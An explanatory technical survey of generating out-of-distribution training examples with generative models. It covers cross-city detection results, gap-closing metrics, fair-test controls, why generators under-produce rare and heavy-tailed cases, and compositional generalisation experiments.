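# Generating out-of-distribution training examples with models trained on in-distribution data

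## Generating the training data that is missing, and measuring whether it helped

Machine-learning models often fail on cases that their training data barely contain. Collecting more of these cases is hard because they tend to be rare, dangerous or expensive to record and label. Some researchers therefore steer a generative model, which produces new images, recordings or text, toward the missing kind of example and train on the results. One difficulty is that the generative model has usually learned mostly from common cases too.

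In driving, for example, models commonly do worse in cities they weren't trained on. In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector, a model that locates vehicles and other objects in camera images, on recordings from Singapore and tested it in Boston. It scored 10.18 on mean average precision (mAP), a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards finding real objects and penalises false alarms. The same detector trained on both cities scored 16.45. *Rethinking Pre-Training and Augmentation for Zero-Shot Cross-City Object Detection* (2026) attributes such drops to differences in road layout, camera viewpoint, vehicle mix and environmental conditions. In *ST3D*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021) cite a fall of over 45% for a laser-based detector moved from American to European cities, though the laser scanner also changed.

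Qian and colleagues then generated images with Singapore's street geometry and Boston's appearance, and trained on these images before training on the real Singapore recordings. The score in Boston rose to 13.06.

### The procedure

The *generator* is the model that makes the synthetic examples. The *downstream model* is the one whose failures are the reason for making them. It can be a classifier, a detector, a forecaster, a language model, or a policy, which chooses a robot's actions. *In-distribution data* come from the same distribution as the downstream model's training set. An *out-of-distribution (OOD) case* is very rare in that distribution, combines familiar elements in a new way, or is absent from it.

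The work begins with a generator, either fitted from scratch or, more often, taken ready-made. For images it is now usually a *diffusion model*, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Its training runs in the opposite direction. A program takes a clean image x₀ and blends it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here ᾱₜ shrinks from near 1 toward 0 as the step number t grows, so noise gradually replaces the image. A neural network predicts ε from xₜ and t, and training reduces its squared error. Once the network predicts noise well, it can generate an image that resembles the training data by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

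Ready-made generators also have gaps. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared seven methods under matched settings in *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*. They note that these generators can handle "cat" or "airplane" but often fail on a Sage Thrasher (a bird) or a lymphocyte (a white blood cell). The usual fix is *fine-tuning*, which means continuing to train an already trained model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. With very few real examples, the generator can overfit to them and produce less varied output.

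A generator trained on common data mostly produces common cases unless it is steered. *Conditioning* gives it an input that specifies what to produce, such as a label, a sentence, a map or a physical quantity. CityGen's generator receives the lane lines and object boxes of a Singapore scene, plus a description of Boston's look that a vision-language model derived from unlabelled Boston video. *Guidance* changes each sampling step of a trained generator to move the unfinished sample toward a chosen property, such as a higher classifier score. Many methods also start from a real photograph with noise added. The result is a near-copy if there is only a little noise, and can differ more from the original as the noise increases.

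The synthetic examples then need labels. Most methods give each one the label of its source. A variant of a cat photograph is labelled a cat, for example, and CityGen reuses the Singapore object boxes because the generated scene keeps the same geometry. This assumes that the generator left the labelled object intact, which becomes less safe to assume as the examples get stranger. *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (2025) uses constraints to keep difficult images within their intended category. When there is no source label, a classifier trained on real data can supply one, as Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2023) describe in *SIO*. This looks least reliable for rare images, which matter most, because a classifier that fails on rare cases will probably mislabel them. Filtering out bad samples carries a similar risk, since a filter built from common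 data may discard the unusual examples that the generator was used to produce.

Last, researchers train the downstream model on the synthetic examples and test it on real OOD data. They can add the synthetic examples to the real ones, replace real examples with synthetic ones at a fixed probability, or, as with CityGen, train on synthetic data first and real data afterwards. Li and colleagues generated five images for each real one, so adding them made the training set six times as large.

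A neighbouring field, *OOD detection*, uses nearly the same tools to train classifiers to withhold an answer when an input belongs to none of their classes. Someone filling a gap in the training data wants the right answer on the unusual input, and would count a refusal as a failure. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to repaint a photograph of, for example, a panda until the bamboo or the railing dominates the image, then trains a model to match the result to labels outside the known classes. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) generates images for both purposes with one method. It samples from the sparse edge of a class to get outliers to reject, and from the dense middle to get extra training images that keep the class label. The extra training images raised accuracy on ImageNet-A,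 a collection of natural photographs that standard classifiers get wrong, from 8.69% to 12.13%.

### Three kinds of missing case

A driving dataset of a million frames might contain four overturned lorries, which are rare but present. It might also contain thousands of buses and thousands of night scenes but no bus at night, which would be a new combination of familiar parts. If all the frames come from Singapore, snow is outside the *support*, the set of cases to which the distribution gives nonzero probability.

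The difference matters because it determines where the missing information could come from. For the lorries, some of it is already in the data. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin, 2026) describes this as sampling from a conditional distribution. One fits a generator to all the data, then draws only from the region of interest, such as patients who suffered a rare adverse event. With only four lorries, though, a generator may have little to learn from. The paper treats the move to a different population separately. When a model built on one hospital's records is used at another, the patients and measurement practices differ, and a generator typically needs some information from the new hospital to imitate it, perhaps unlabelled records or a handful of labels.

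Snow is the hard case because it lies outside the support of the training data. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) shows that the ability to generalise depends strongly on whether the shift extends the support, and that going beyond the observed data requires assumptions about the form of the function being learned. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows that, under certain conditions, one can rewrite a problem outside the support as one of combining familiar parts. Combining parts also requires assumptions. For example, a generator can produce a convincing image of a bus at night only if darkness changes how buses look in roughly the same way as it changes the cars and lorries in the data.

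The boundaries are also less clear than the definitions suggest. An event with a one-in-ten-million chance of appearing in any frame lies inside the support but will most likely be absent from a million frames. The boundaries also depend on which model's data is meant. An off-the-shelf image generator has learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, many of them snowy, so a case outside the detector's data may be ordinary for the generator. The outside information then comes from the generator's own training. Whether its images add anything to the photographs it learned from is a separate dispute.

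CityGen provides a rough estimate of how much the outside information helped. When Qian and colleagues replaced the descriptions of Boston with descriptions of Singapore and changed nothing else, the score in Boston fell from 13.06 to 11.24. The full method had gained 2.88 points over the detector trained on Singapore alone, so more than 60% of the gain depended on the descriptions of Boston.

### The share of the gap closed

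Measuring the benefit takes three scores on the same real OOD test set. The *baseline* is the downstream model trained without the synthetic examples. The *oracle* is the downstream model trained on real data from the target distribution, the data that one wishes one had. Between them, usually, sits the model trained with synthetic examples. Then:

share of the gap closed = (synthetic score − baseline score) / (oracle score − baseline score)

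In a hypothetical example, the baseline scores 60, the oracle scores 80, and the model trained with synthetic examples scores 72. The synthetic examples closed 12 points of the 20-point gap, or 60%. A researcher could also truthfully report that the model reached 90% of the oracle's score (72/80), but that figure is misleading because the baseline had already reached 75% without any synthetic data.

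Yang and colleagues already use this fraction for detectors and call it the "closed gap". Research on AI alignment calls the same ratio "performance gap recovered", which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces to a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues on strong models trained by weaker ones.

For CityGen's detector the share comes to 46%, against 79% of the oracle's score. Qian and colleagues also tested two other kinds of downstream model, and there the same formula gives very different answers:

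| Downstream task in Boston | Baseline | With CityGen images | Oracle | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection (mAP, higher is better) | 10.18 | 13.06 | 16.45 | 46% |
| Segmentation of a bird's-eye map (overlap score, higher is better) | 43.47 | 50.84 | 76.01 | 23% |
| Planning (collision rate in %, lower is better) | 0.442 | 0.350 | 0.373 | 133% |

Qian and colleagues describe the segmentation result as "substantially narrowing the gap" to the oracle, which is generous for 23%.

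A share above 100% looks like an error and usually isn't one. The oracle is only one model trained on one finite set of real data, and another model can beat it by drawing on more or different material. Yang and colleagues report a share of 116% for a detector that combined labelled American recordings, unlabelled German ones and the typical size of German cars; the oracle had only the labelled German data. (No generator was involved. Their method lets the detector label the new recordings itself.)

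A negative share means the model did worse with the intervention than without it. Changing the metric alone can flip the sign. In another of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, an older method that rescales cars to the target region's sizes closed −38% of the gap when they scored boxes from above, and +6% when they scored the same boxes in full 3D.

The share also becomes unstable when the gap between the oracle and the baseline is small. A one-point error in the synthetic score moves the share by 5 percentage points when the gap is 20 points, but by 50 when the gap is two. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) raises this concern about a test of 500 mathematics problems, where each problem is worth 0.2 points. The gap between the weak model and the ceiling was 8.2 points on that test and 10.8 on a larger one. The share is safer to read alongside the three raw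 scores.

### What a fair test needs

One control is equal data volume. If the number of passes stays the same, a training set six times as large also means six times as many updates, and the extra training might help regardless of what the images show. Zhang and colleagues make 20% of each training batch synthetic and keep the number of updates fixed. Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, hold the total number of frames constant while replacing real frames with generated ones. Qian and colleagues match the number of training steps, but their oracle was trained on 28,130 samples and the baseline on 12,435, so part of the gap between them may reflect the amount of data rather than the change of city.

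It also helps to compare against the same number of images generated without the special steering. Du and colleagues did this with a generic prompt asking for a high-quality photo of each class, and accuracy on ImageNet-A reached 11.18%. Most of the rise from 8.69% to 12.13% was therefore possible without their method. Randomly distorting the real photographs, which takes much less computation, did slightly better than the generic prompt, at 11.39%.

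The test set has to consist of real OOD cases, scored separately from in-distribution ones. *Frozen High-Resolution Inference for Cross-City Object Detection* (Kim, 2026) describes an entry to a contest whose server returned a single score for a hidden mixture of images from the training city and a new city. Running the detector at a higher resolution raised that score from 0.327 to 0.365. Kim points out that this does not show that the detector improved in the new city, because the gain could have come from the training city.

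Even a clean test set can mislead if its labels follow different rules from the training data's. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) stresses that datasets name, split and merge categories differently. A detector can therefore give a sensible answer that is scored as wrong. An oracle trained on target labels learns the target's labeling conventions, so part of the measured gap between the two comes from differences in labeling, which more realistic images won't remove.

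Finally, researchers need to check that in-distribution accuracy has not fallen. *Revisiting Cross-Domain Problem for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024) tested Yang and colleagues' detectors on the American recordings they were first trained on. As the detectors improved on the German data, their performance on the American data dropped significantly. That drop may be acceptable for a car that will only drive in Germany, but it could cancel the benefit for a system that must also keep handling the common cases.

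## Why a generator fitted to common data under-produces rare cases

A generator usually produces rare cases less often than they occur in its training data, and the ones it does produce look too much alike. There are at least five reasons for this. Some weaken as the dataset grows, but others come from the network itself or from how people sample from it.

### Too few examples

Take an event with probability 0.001, such as an overturned lorry in a collection of traffic incidents. The chance that a dataset of 1,000 incidents contains none is

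(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.37

If one incident in 1,000 involves an overturned lorry, about 37% of datasets of 1,000 incidents have no example for a generator to learn from. Another 37% have exactly one, and the remaining 26% have two or more. The average over many datasets matches the true rate, but a researcher has only one dataset. A dataset needs about 3,000 incidents to have a 95% chance of including at least one overturned lorry.

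Rare kinds of case can together make up a large share of the cases a system must handle. Researchers call these kinds the *long tail*. Suppose there are 200 of them, each with probability 0.001, so that together they make up 20% of all cases. A dataset of 1,000 cases will miss about 74 of the 200 kinds, so about 7% of future cases will be of a kind absent from the generator's training data. The statistician I. J. Good, crediting Alan Turing, showed that one can estimate this share well without knowing what the missing kinds are, by dividing the number of kinds that appear exactly once by the size of the dataset. In this example, about 74 kinds would appear exactly once, which also gives about 7%.

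A handful of examples is often not enough either. Chen, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Conditional—Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model*, trained diffusion models on a version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which some classes have very few images, such as "red wine" with 13. An ordinary diffusion model made inferior pictures of red wine, and samples for rare classes generally clustered around the few training images. Showing the rare images more often during training to compensate leads to more overfitting.

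Chen and colleagues changed the training loss instead. In the early denoising steps, when the rough layout forms, they pull the model's prediction with the class label toward its prediction without the label. This lets the model use layouts learned from common classes when it generates rare ones. A second loss term pushes the network's internal representations of different images apart. Images of the rare classes became more varied and realistic, while the common classes kept their quality. However, the shared layouts only help with what red wine has in common with other things, and the model still has to learn the details specific to red wine from 13 photographs.

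### A weak training signal

Even when the dataset contains a rare class in the right proportion, training does little to make the generator match it. Many generators learn by maximising the probability that they give to the training data. With unlimited data this amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution p and the model's distribution q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p · ln(p/q)

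Suppose a class has probability 0.001, the model gives it half that, and everything else is correct apart from the small amount of probability left over. Then

KL = 0.001 · ln(0.001/0.0005) + 0.999 · ln(0.999/0.9995) ≈ 0.0002

If a model produces a class half as often as it should, and that class makes up half the data, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model increases by 0.14 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit). That is over 700 times the increase for a class that makes up 0.1% of the data. The divergence becomes infinite if the model gives the rare class no probability, but it becomes large only when that probability is very close to zero. Producing the rare class a hundred times too rarely adds only 0.0036 nats.

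An error this small is also hard to detect. If two models differ only in that one gives the rare class half as much probability as the other, it takes about 50,000 held-out examples for the difference in their average loss to reach two standard errors.

Diffusion models minimise a squared error in predicted noise rather than this divergence directly, but the same imbalance affects them. With 256 examples in each training batch, 77% of batches contain no example of a class with probability 0.001. Class labels solve part of the problem by letting the user choose how often to generate a rare class, but they don't give the network more training on that class. They also don't help with rare variations that nobody has labelled, such as a lorry on its side among thousands of images labelled "lorry".

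### Poor estimates in low-density regions

A diffusion model works by learning the *score*, the gradient of the logarithm of the data's density:

s(x) = ∇ₓ log p(x)

The score at each point x is a vector pointing in the direction in which the density rises fastest relative to its current value. Predicting the noise in an image amounts to estimating the score, because the best noise prediction equals −√(1 − ᾱₜ) times the score of the noised data. Sampling starts from noise and follows the estimated scores toward realistic images.

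The training loss averages the squared error of the model's estimate over the training data, so a mistake counts in proportion to how many examples lie nearby. Suppose the squared error is 0.01 nearly everywhere but 1 in a region that holds a thousandth of the data. The hundredfold larger error in that region raises the loss by only about 10%, from 0.01 to about 0.011. This matters less at high noise levels, because the noise spreads common examples into the sparse regions. As the noise fades, the sampler relies on estimates that were trained on few examples in those regions.

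*Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is often the main reason diffusion models fail when combined to produce something new. Its motivating example is a laboratory that may have tested two drugs separately but never together. If the drugs act independently, the distribution for both drugs is proportional to P₁ · P₂ / P₀, where P₀ describes untreated cells. Its score is then s₁ + s₂ − s₀, so in principle no data on the combination are necessary.

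Suppose a measurement averages 0 in untreated cells and 3 under either drug alone, always with a standard deviation of 1. The formula puts the average under both drugs at 6, so half of the cells given both drugs lie above 6, but only 0.13% of the cells given one drug do. With 1,000 cells per drug, about one cell per drug lies in this region, where the estimated score has to be right, and almost certainly no untreated cells do.

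Soiffer and colleagues distinguish this estimation error from a sampling error, which arises because adding scores is not exactly correct while noise is still present. Recent methods reduce the sampling error by running many samples in parallel and reweighting them during sampling. When the target lay in a sparse region of the source distributions, however, the estimation error often dominated and the reweighting reinforced it. The paper conjectures that in certain settings no change to the sampling procedure can efficiently solve the problem. If so, generating such cases would require different training or more data.

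### Tails that are too light

More data helps with every problem described so far, but it can't fully fix a limit that comes from the form of the network. This limit matters when the rare cases are extreme values of a quantity such as rainfall or financial losses.

A function is *L-Lipschitz* if its outputs for two inputs never differ by more than L times the distance between the inputs. Networks built from linear layers and standard activation functions have this property for some finite L. (Attention layers, common in current generators, don't have it over unbounded inputs, so the argument applies to those generators less directly.) If Z is standard Gaussian noise and f is an L-Lipschitz function that returns a single number, then

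P( f(Z) − E[f(Z)] > t ) ≤ exp(−t² / 2L²)

With L = 1 and t = 5, the right-hand side is exp(−12.5), or just under 4 in a million. By contrast, a Pareto distribution of index 2, a common model for extreme losses, has P(X > x) = 1/x² for x above 1. Its mean is 2, so values more than 5 above the mean are those beyond 7. These make up about 2% of the distribution, over 5,000 times the bound for the network.

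A larger L only moves the problem to more extreme values. With L = 10, the bound at t = 5 is 0.88, which rules out almost nothing. At t = 100 it is about 2 × 10⁻²², whereas the Pareto distribution exceeds 100 once in 10,000 draws. *Financial Tail Risk Beyond Lipschitz Continuity via Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport* (2026) points out that common techniques for stabilising training also tend to keep L small. The paper gives a version of the bound around the median and extends the argument to diffusion samplers, whose output is a Lipschitz function of all the noise injected during sampling. *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models* (2025) proves that generators with Gaussian input noise have light tails around their mean, and that a broader family of input distributions gives only somewhat heavier tails.

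*Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (Priyank Jaini and colleagues, 2019) proves the general theorem that no Lipschitz function can turn a light-tailed variable into a heavy-tailed one. A variable X has a *heavy* right tail if the average of exp(λX) is infinite for every λ > 0, and a light one otherwise. The proof is short in one dimension. If T is M-Lipschitz, then T(Z) is at most T(0) + M|Z|, so the average of exp(λT(Z)) is at most exp(λT(0)) times the average of exp(λM|Z|). Since Z is light-tailed, the average of exp(λM|Z|) is finite when λ is small enough, so T(Z) is light-tailed too.

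Two papers applied similar reasoning to generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator trained to produce samples that a classifier labels as real. Oriol (2021), in *On some theoretical limitations of Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that GANs fed with Gaussian noise cannot produce heavy-tailed distributions. *Pareto GAN* (2021) covers uniform noise, which is more limiting because a Lipschitz function of a bounded input has a bounded output. In its demonstration, a GAN trained on a mixture of two Cauchy distributions, which have very heavy tails, generated only samples between −15 and 15. A single standard Cauchy distribution has about 4% of its probability outside that range.

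Jaini and colleagues noted two ways around the theorem: starting from heavy-tailed noise, or using a function that isn't Lipschitz. They pursued heavy-tailed noise, while *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024) explores functions that stretch extreme inputs without limit. *Financial Tail Risk Beyond Lipschitz Continuity* matches regions of the noise to individual data points, so the output can jump at the border between regions. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) adapts flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, to heavy-tailed data.

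These generators can produce extremes, but someone has to estimate how heavy the tail should be, and extreme observations are scarce by definition. The usual estimate of a Pareto index from the k largest observations has a relative standard error of about 1/√k. With 25 extreme observations and a true index of 2, the standard error is about 0.4. At the true index, 1% of extreme events are more than ten times the threshold for counting as extreme. An estimate one standard error too high (2.4) puts that share at 0.4%, and an estimate one standard error too low (1.6) puts it at 2.5%. A generator with the right kind of tail can therefore understate or overstate the frequency of the worst cases by a factor of about 2.5.

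The theorem matters less for photographs because pixel values have a fixed range, so an image of an overturned lorry isn't an extreme value in this sense. If a generator leaves out such images, one of the other reasons is more likely to be the cause.

### Sampling that favours typical cases

A generator that has learned a rare case correctly may still not produce it, because people often sample in a way that makes common cases more common. Imagine a density with two well-separated peaks of the same shape, one holding 90% of the probability and the other 10%. Squaring the density and rescaling it leaves the smaller peak with

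0.1² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.01 / 0.82 ≈ 1.2%

Image generators do something related to this in *classifier-free guidance*, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans proposed in 2022. During training, the program randomly leaves out the condition c, such as the text prompt, so that one network learns to predict the noise both with and without it. At each sampling step the program combines the two predictions:

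ε̂ = ε(xₜ, t) + w · [ε(xₜ, t, c) − ε(xₜ, t)]

With w = 1, the result is the ordinary prediction given the prompt. Larger values exaggerate the prompt's effect, making images clearer and closer to the prompt but less varied. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* that the standard measure comparing whole sets of generated and real images is best at small values of w, while a standard measure of individual image quality keeps improving as w rises.

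The formula is meant to produce a density proportional to p(x|c)^w · p(x)^(1−w). For w = 2 this is p(x|c)² / p(x), which has the same effect as squaring p(x|c) only if the unprompted density p(x) is equally high at both peaks. If p(x) also splits 90 to 10 between them, dividing by it cancels the effect of squaring, and the smaller peak keeps its 10%.

Guidance doesn't sample from that density either, because multiplying two densities and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise first. Soiffer and colleagues give an example with two Gaussians centred on zero, with variances of 0.1 and 10. Multiplying the square roots of their densities should give a variance of 0.198. Adding half of each score during a noise-free version of the sampling procedure gives a variance of 1, about five times too large.

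Pfrommer and colleagues solved a simplified case exactly to find out what guidance does instead. They describe the images for a given prompt as a mixture of several Gaussian clusters, and the unprompted images as one Gaussian, because generators produce much cruder images without a prompt. Guidance then has two effects. It pushes each cluster away from the overall centre, and it favours samples close to the one the generator would produce from a starting noise of zero. In their one-dimensional example, the data sit around −3 and 3. By their formula, the typical guided sample at w = 3 lies about 8 from the centre, well outside the data, whereas sharpening each peak would have left it at 3.

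A factor proportional to exp(−(w − 1)/(2w) · ‖z‖²), in suitable units, pulls samples toward the zero-noise sample, where z is the starting noise that leads to a given sample. The coefficient (w − 1)/(2w) is 0.25 at w = 2 and 0.46 at w = 12, and never exceeds 0.5. Partly for this reason, the loss of variety has a proven limit. Raising a density to the power w has no such limit, and at w = 12 the smaller of the two peaks above would almost disappear.

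They then tested this on an image generator, FLUX.2-klein, with prompts that had two roughly equally common outcomes, such as an animal facing left or right. For each prompt, they reused the same 512 starting noises as they varied w from 1 to 12. As w increased, a larger share of images showed the same outcome as the near-zero-noise sample, though the other outcome never disappeared. Simple sharpening, by contrast, would leave an exactly even split unchanged.

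The main figure shows the five prompts with the largest increases, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its usual size. Pfrommer and colleagues excluded prompts whose less common outcome made up under 15% of the images, so they didn't test rare outcomes of 10% or less. They also acknowledge that their model unrealistically gives prompted and unprompted images the same spread within each cluster.

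Guidance may also remove the borderline cases that are most useful for training a classifier. Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, found that guidance steers samples away from the boundary between classes, where the condition is hardest to learn. Denoising is biased toward common samples even without guidance. Losses of variety can also accumulate when new generators are trained on the output of old ones.

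### Testing generators on cases they have never seen

Ready-made generators are hard to test on cases absent from their training data, because outsiders rarely know what that data contains. Some researchers instead train small generators from scratch on simulated scenes and leave out chosen cases. In the best-known experiments of this kind, reported in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on videos of simple shapes that move according to the laws of mechanics. The models received the first frame or first few frames of a video and generated the rest. Because a simulator produced the videos, the researchers knew exactly how each one should continue.

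In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on still images. They gave the generator a number, such as a circle's radius in pixels, and checked whether the image matched it. In the table, the results for speed and falling objects come from Kang and colleagues and the rest from Sethi and colleagues.

| What the generator had to get right | Familiar cases | New combinations | New values between trained ones | New values outside the trained range |
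|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a ball (error, lower is better) | 0.012 | – | – | 0.427 |
| Falling objects (physically implausible videos) | 2% | 10% | – | – |
| Size of a circle (accuracy) | 100% | – | 96.8% | 51.5% |
| Position of a circle (accuracy) | 100% | – | 97.4% | 29.7% |
| Rotation of an arrow (accuracy) | 100% | – | 100% | 68.0% |
| Number of circles (accuracy) | 100% | – | – | 52.5% |

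In Kang and colleagues' tests, the generators were nearly perfect on familiar cases, meaning new videos with sizes and speeds from the trained range. Their speed error was 0.012, close to the 0.010 error found when measuring speed in the simulator's own videos. Because the test videos were new, the generators weren't just replaying the training set.

### New combinations

For the falling objects, Kang and colleagues used eight types of object, such as jars, bars and balls, and put four of them in each scene along with a red ball. They held back ten of the 70 possible selections for testing. With six selections in the training data, people judged 67% of the generated test videos physically implausible. The figure fell to 18% with 30 selections and 10% with 60. For a smaller model trained on the same 60 selections, it was 24%.

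Each selection came with another 100,000 videos, so the improvement could have come from the dataset's larger size rather than its greater variety. Sethi and colleagues separated these effects by varying the share of combinations included in the training data and the number of images per combination. Generators trained on many combinations with a few images each did better than those trained on few combinations with many images each. A team that can afford a few more recordings should therefore probably record new combinations.

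When two features always occur together, a generator may be unable to separate them. In another of Kang and colleagues' experiments, the training videos contained only red balls and blue squares. When the opening frames showed a blue ball, the generator turned it into a blue square, and when they showed a red square, it produced a ball. This happened in all 1,400 tests. Kang and colleagues compared other pairs of features in the same way and found that the generator preserved colour most reliably, then size, then speed, and shape least of all. For someone making training data, this is worse than a blurry picture because the label "ball" would be attached to an image of a square.

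*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) examined why some combinations succeed by testing generators on scenes with more objects than they had seen in training. Only some generators succeeded, and in those the score at each pixel depended on few other pixels and few parts of the instruction. Enforcing this locality made a previously failing generator succeed, which is stronger evidence that locality contributes to success than the correlation alone.

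The training method also matters. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) trained generators on four combinations of gender, hair colour and smiling in photographs of faces and tested them on the others. It links success on the unseen combinations to training on continuous quantities rather than discrete tokens, and to having complete information about each feature during training. Real datasets often have unlabelled factors, so complete information may be difficult to provide.

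Locality also suggests that combinations should be easy when their parts occupy separate areas, like a couch and a painting in a room, because a generator can draw each part as it usually would. A bus in the dark is harder because darkness changes every pixel of the bus. Soiffer and colleagues' drug example is harder still, because the combined result looks like neither of its ingredients. All of this assumes that the generator has already learned the ingredients. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) describes a way to produce unseen combinations from a trained generator without retraining it, but lists the need for familiar basic factors as a key limitation.

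### New values

In Kang and colleagues' test with a ball moving at constant speed, the error for speeds and sizes outside the trained range was about 35 times the error inside it. Scaling up didn't reliably help. For a mid-sized model, the error outside the range was 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with three million.

Values in a gap within the training range are easier if the gap is small. When the training speeds ran from 1.0 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4.0, balls that started at a speed in between tended to speed up or slow down toward one of the trained ranges. With a narrower gap, the generator mostly got the missing speeds right. In collisions between two balls, it also did well on combinations of speeds surrounded by trained combinations. *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations* (2024) had also reported that diffusion models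 can produce in-between values without having seen examples.

Kang and colleagues conclude that the generators imitate the closest training example instead of learning a general rule. In one experiment, they trained a generator on fast balls moving to the right and then gave it slow ones, which it tended to speed up. When they added mirror-image videos to the training set, some slow balls reversed direction, apparently because a slow ball moving right is about as close to a fast ball moving left as to some of the fast balls moving right. Mirroring images is a standard way to enlarge a dataset, but here it introduced a new kind of error.

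Sethi and colleagues' results are a little more favourable. They trained generators on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels. The generators still succeeded at radii of 3 and 24, but failed at 1 and from 27 upward. At every radius outside the training range except 1, the circles were closer to the requested size than the nearest trained size was, so the generators did extrapolate somewhat. Increasing the dataset from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference to how far they could extrapolate.

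Results also varied widely between training runs, which the averages in the table don't show. Of ten generators trained on the same rotation task from different random starting points, four handled every missing angle almost perfectly and three failed badly at the angles farthest from the training data. Someone with no real examples of the missing case couldn't tell which kind of generator they had.

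Design choices also affected the results, but not in a consistent direction. An older network architecture, the U-Net, raised accuracy on unseen counts from 52.5% to 79.6% but lowered it on unseen rotations from 68% to 11.2%. Working on compressed images, as many ready-made generators do, reduced accuracy on unseen sizes from 51.5% to 7.1%. Dividing the compressed image into 64 patches instead of 16 raised that accuracy to 36.1%.

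### Large ready-made generators

These were small models in artificial worlds, and a large generator is trained on so much data that fewer cases are new to it. But when Sethi and colleagues tried eight ready-made text-to-image models on the same tasks, none followed the requested size, and the best produced the right number of objects 58% of the time.

Some of the missing ability may exist inside the models without reaching the output. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) cites Kang and colleagues and a 2026 study as evidence that larger video models still fail to extrapolate basic mechanics. It also shows that one can tell from a video generator's internal activity whether a scene is physically plausible, even when its video breaks the same physical laws.

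Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming in Distribution*, found something similar with real accidents. They collected 1,487 clips of events such as a child tripping on a pavement or a cook making a mistake, cut each clip at the moment when the accident became unavoidable, and asked video generators to continue it. With no hint in the prompt, the generators tended to return the scene to normal instead of showing the accident. The researchers then had a multimodal language model, which can interpret video as well as text, describe what was about to go wrong. When they added its description to the prompt, the continuations came closer to what had really happened. The language model had seen only the part of the clip before the cut, so the useful information came from its training rather than from extra footage.

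## Generated images against retrieved real images

Large image generators learn what to draw from captioned photographs, so a researcher with access to those photographs could train a model on them directly instead of on generated images. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) compared the two options on five recognition tasks in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*. The real photographs matched or beat the generated images on every task.

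Geng and colleagues compared generated images with real ones, targeting both sets at the same tasks. Earlier work had seemed to favour generated images, because a model trained on images generated for particular tasks outperformed one trained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned web images, even though the generator had itself learned from LAION-2B. But only the generated images in that comparison were targeted at the tasks, so it didn't separate the effect of targeting from the effect of using generated images.

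### The retrieval experiment

The researchers made the generated set by having a language model write captions based on each class name and feeding them to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on LAION-2B. They made the retrieved set by searching LAION-2B for captions containing the class name, or for images and captions close to it according to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They removed retrieved images that duplicated test images. From each set, they kept the 30% of images that best matched their class.

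They then fine-tuned a CLIP image encoder on one set or the other and tested it on everyday objects (ImageNet), textures, aircraft, cars and flowers. They measured accuracy in two ways. In a *zero-shot* test the model matches each picture to the class names directly. In a *linear probe*, a simple classifier learns from the encoder's outputs on the benchmark's own training images, which shows how well the encoder separates the classes. The linear-probe results for types of aircraft were:

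| Images used for fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9% |
| 139,000 generated | 68.7% |
| 250,000 generated | 70.7% |
| 500,000 generated | about 72% |
| 15,000 retrieved | about 72% |
| 139,000 retrieved | 82.7% |

Generated images helped most on the aircraft task. If the model trained on 139,000 retrieved photographs is used in place of the oracle, training on the same number of generated images closed 21% of the gap, and training on 500,000 closed about 40%. It took roughly 33 generated images to match the benefit of one photograph, but even at that ratio, generated images led to a lower score in the zero-shot test. The model trained on 500,000 generated images scored 28.9%, against 39.5% for the one trained on 15,000 photographs.

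On textures, 110,000 generated images raised zero-shot accuracy from 56.3% to 59.6%, but adding more lowered it again. On ImageNet, cars and flowers, generated images could lower zero-shot accuracy, whereas retrieved photographs didn't lower it on any task. Mixing the two didn't help either. Adding generated images of aircraft to the full set of retrieved ones significantly lowered accuracy.

Geng and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Generated images contain artefacts such as blurred edges, and they misrepresent details that define the class. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but generated ones often had the wrong arrangement of engines or wheels.

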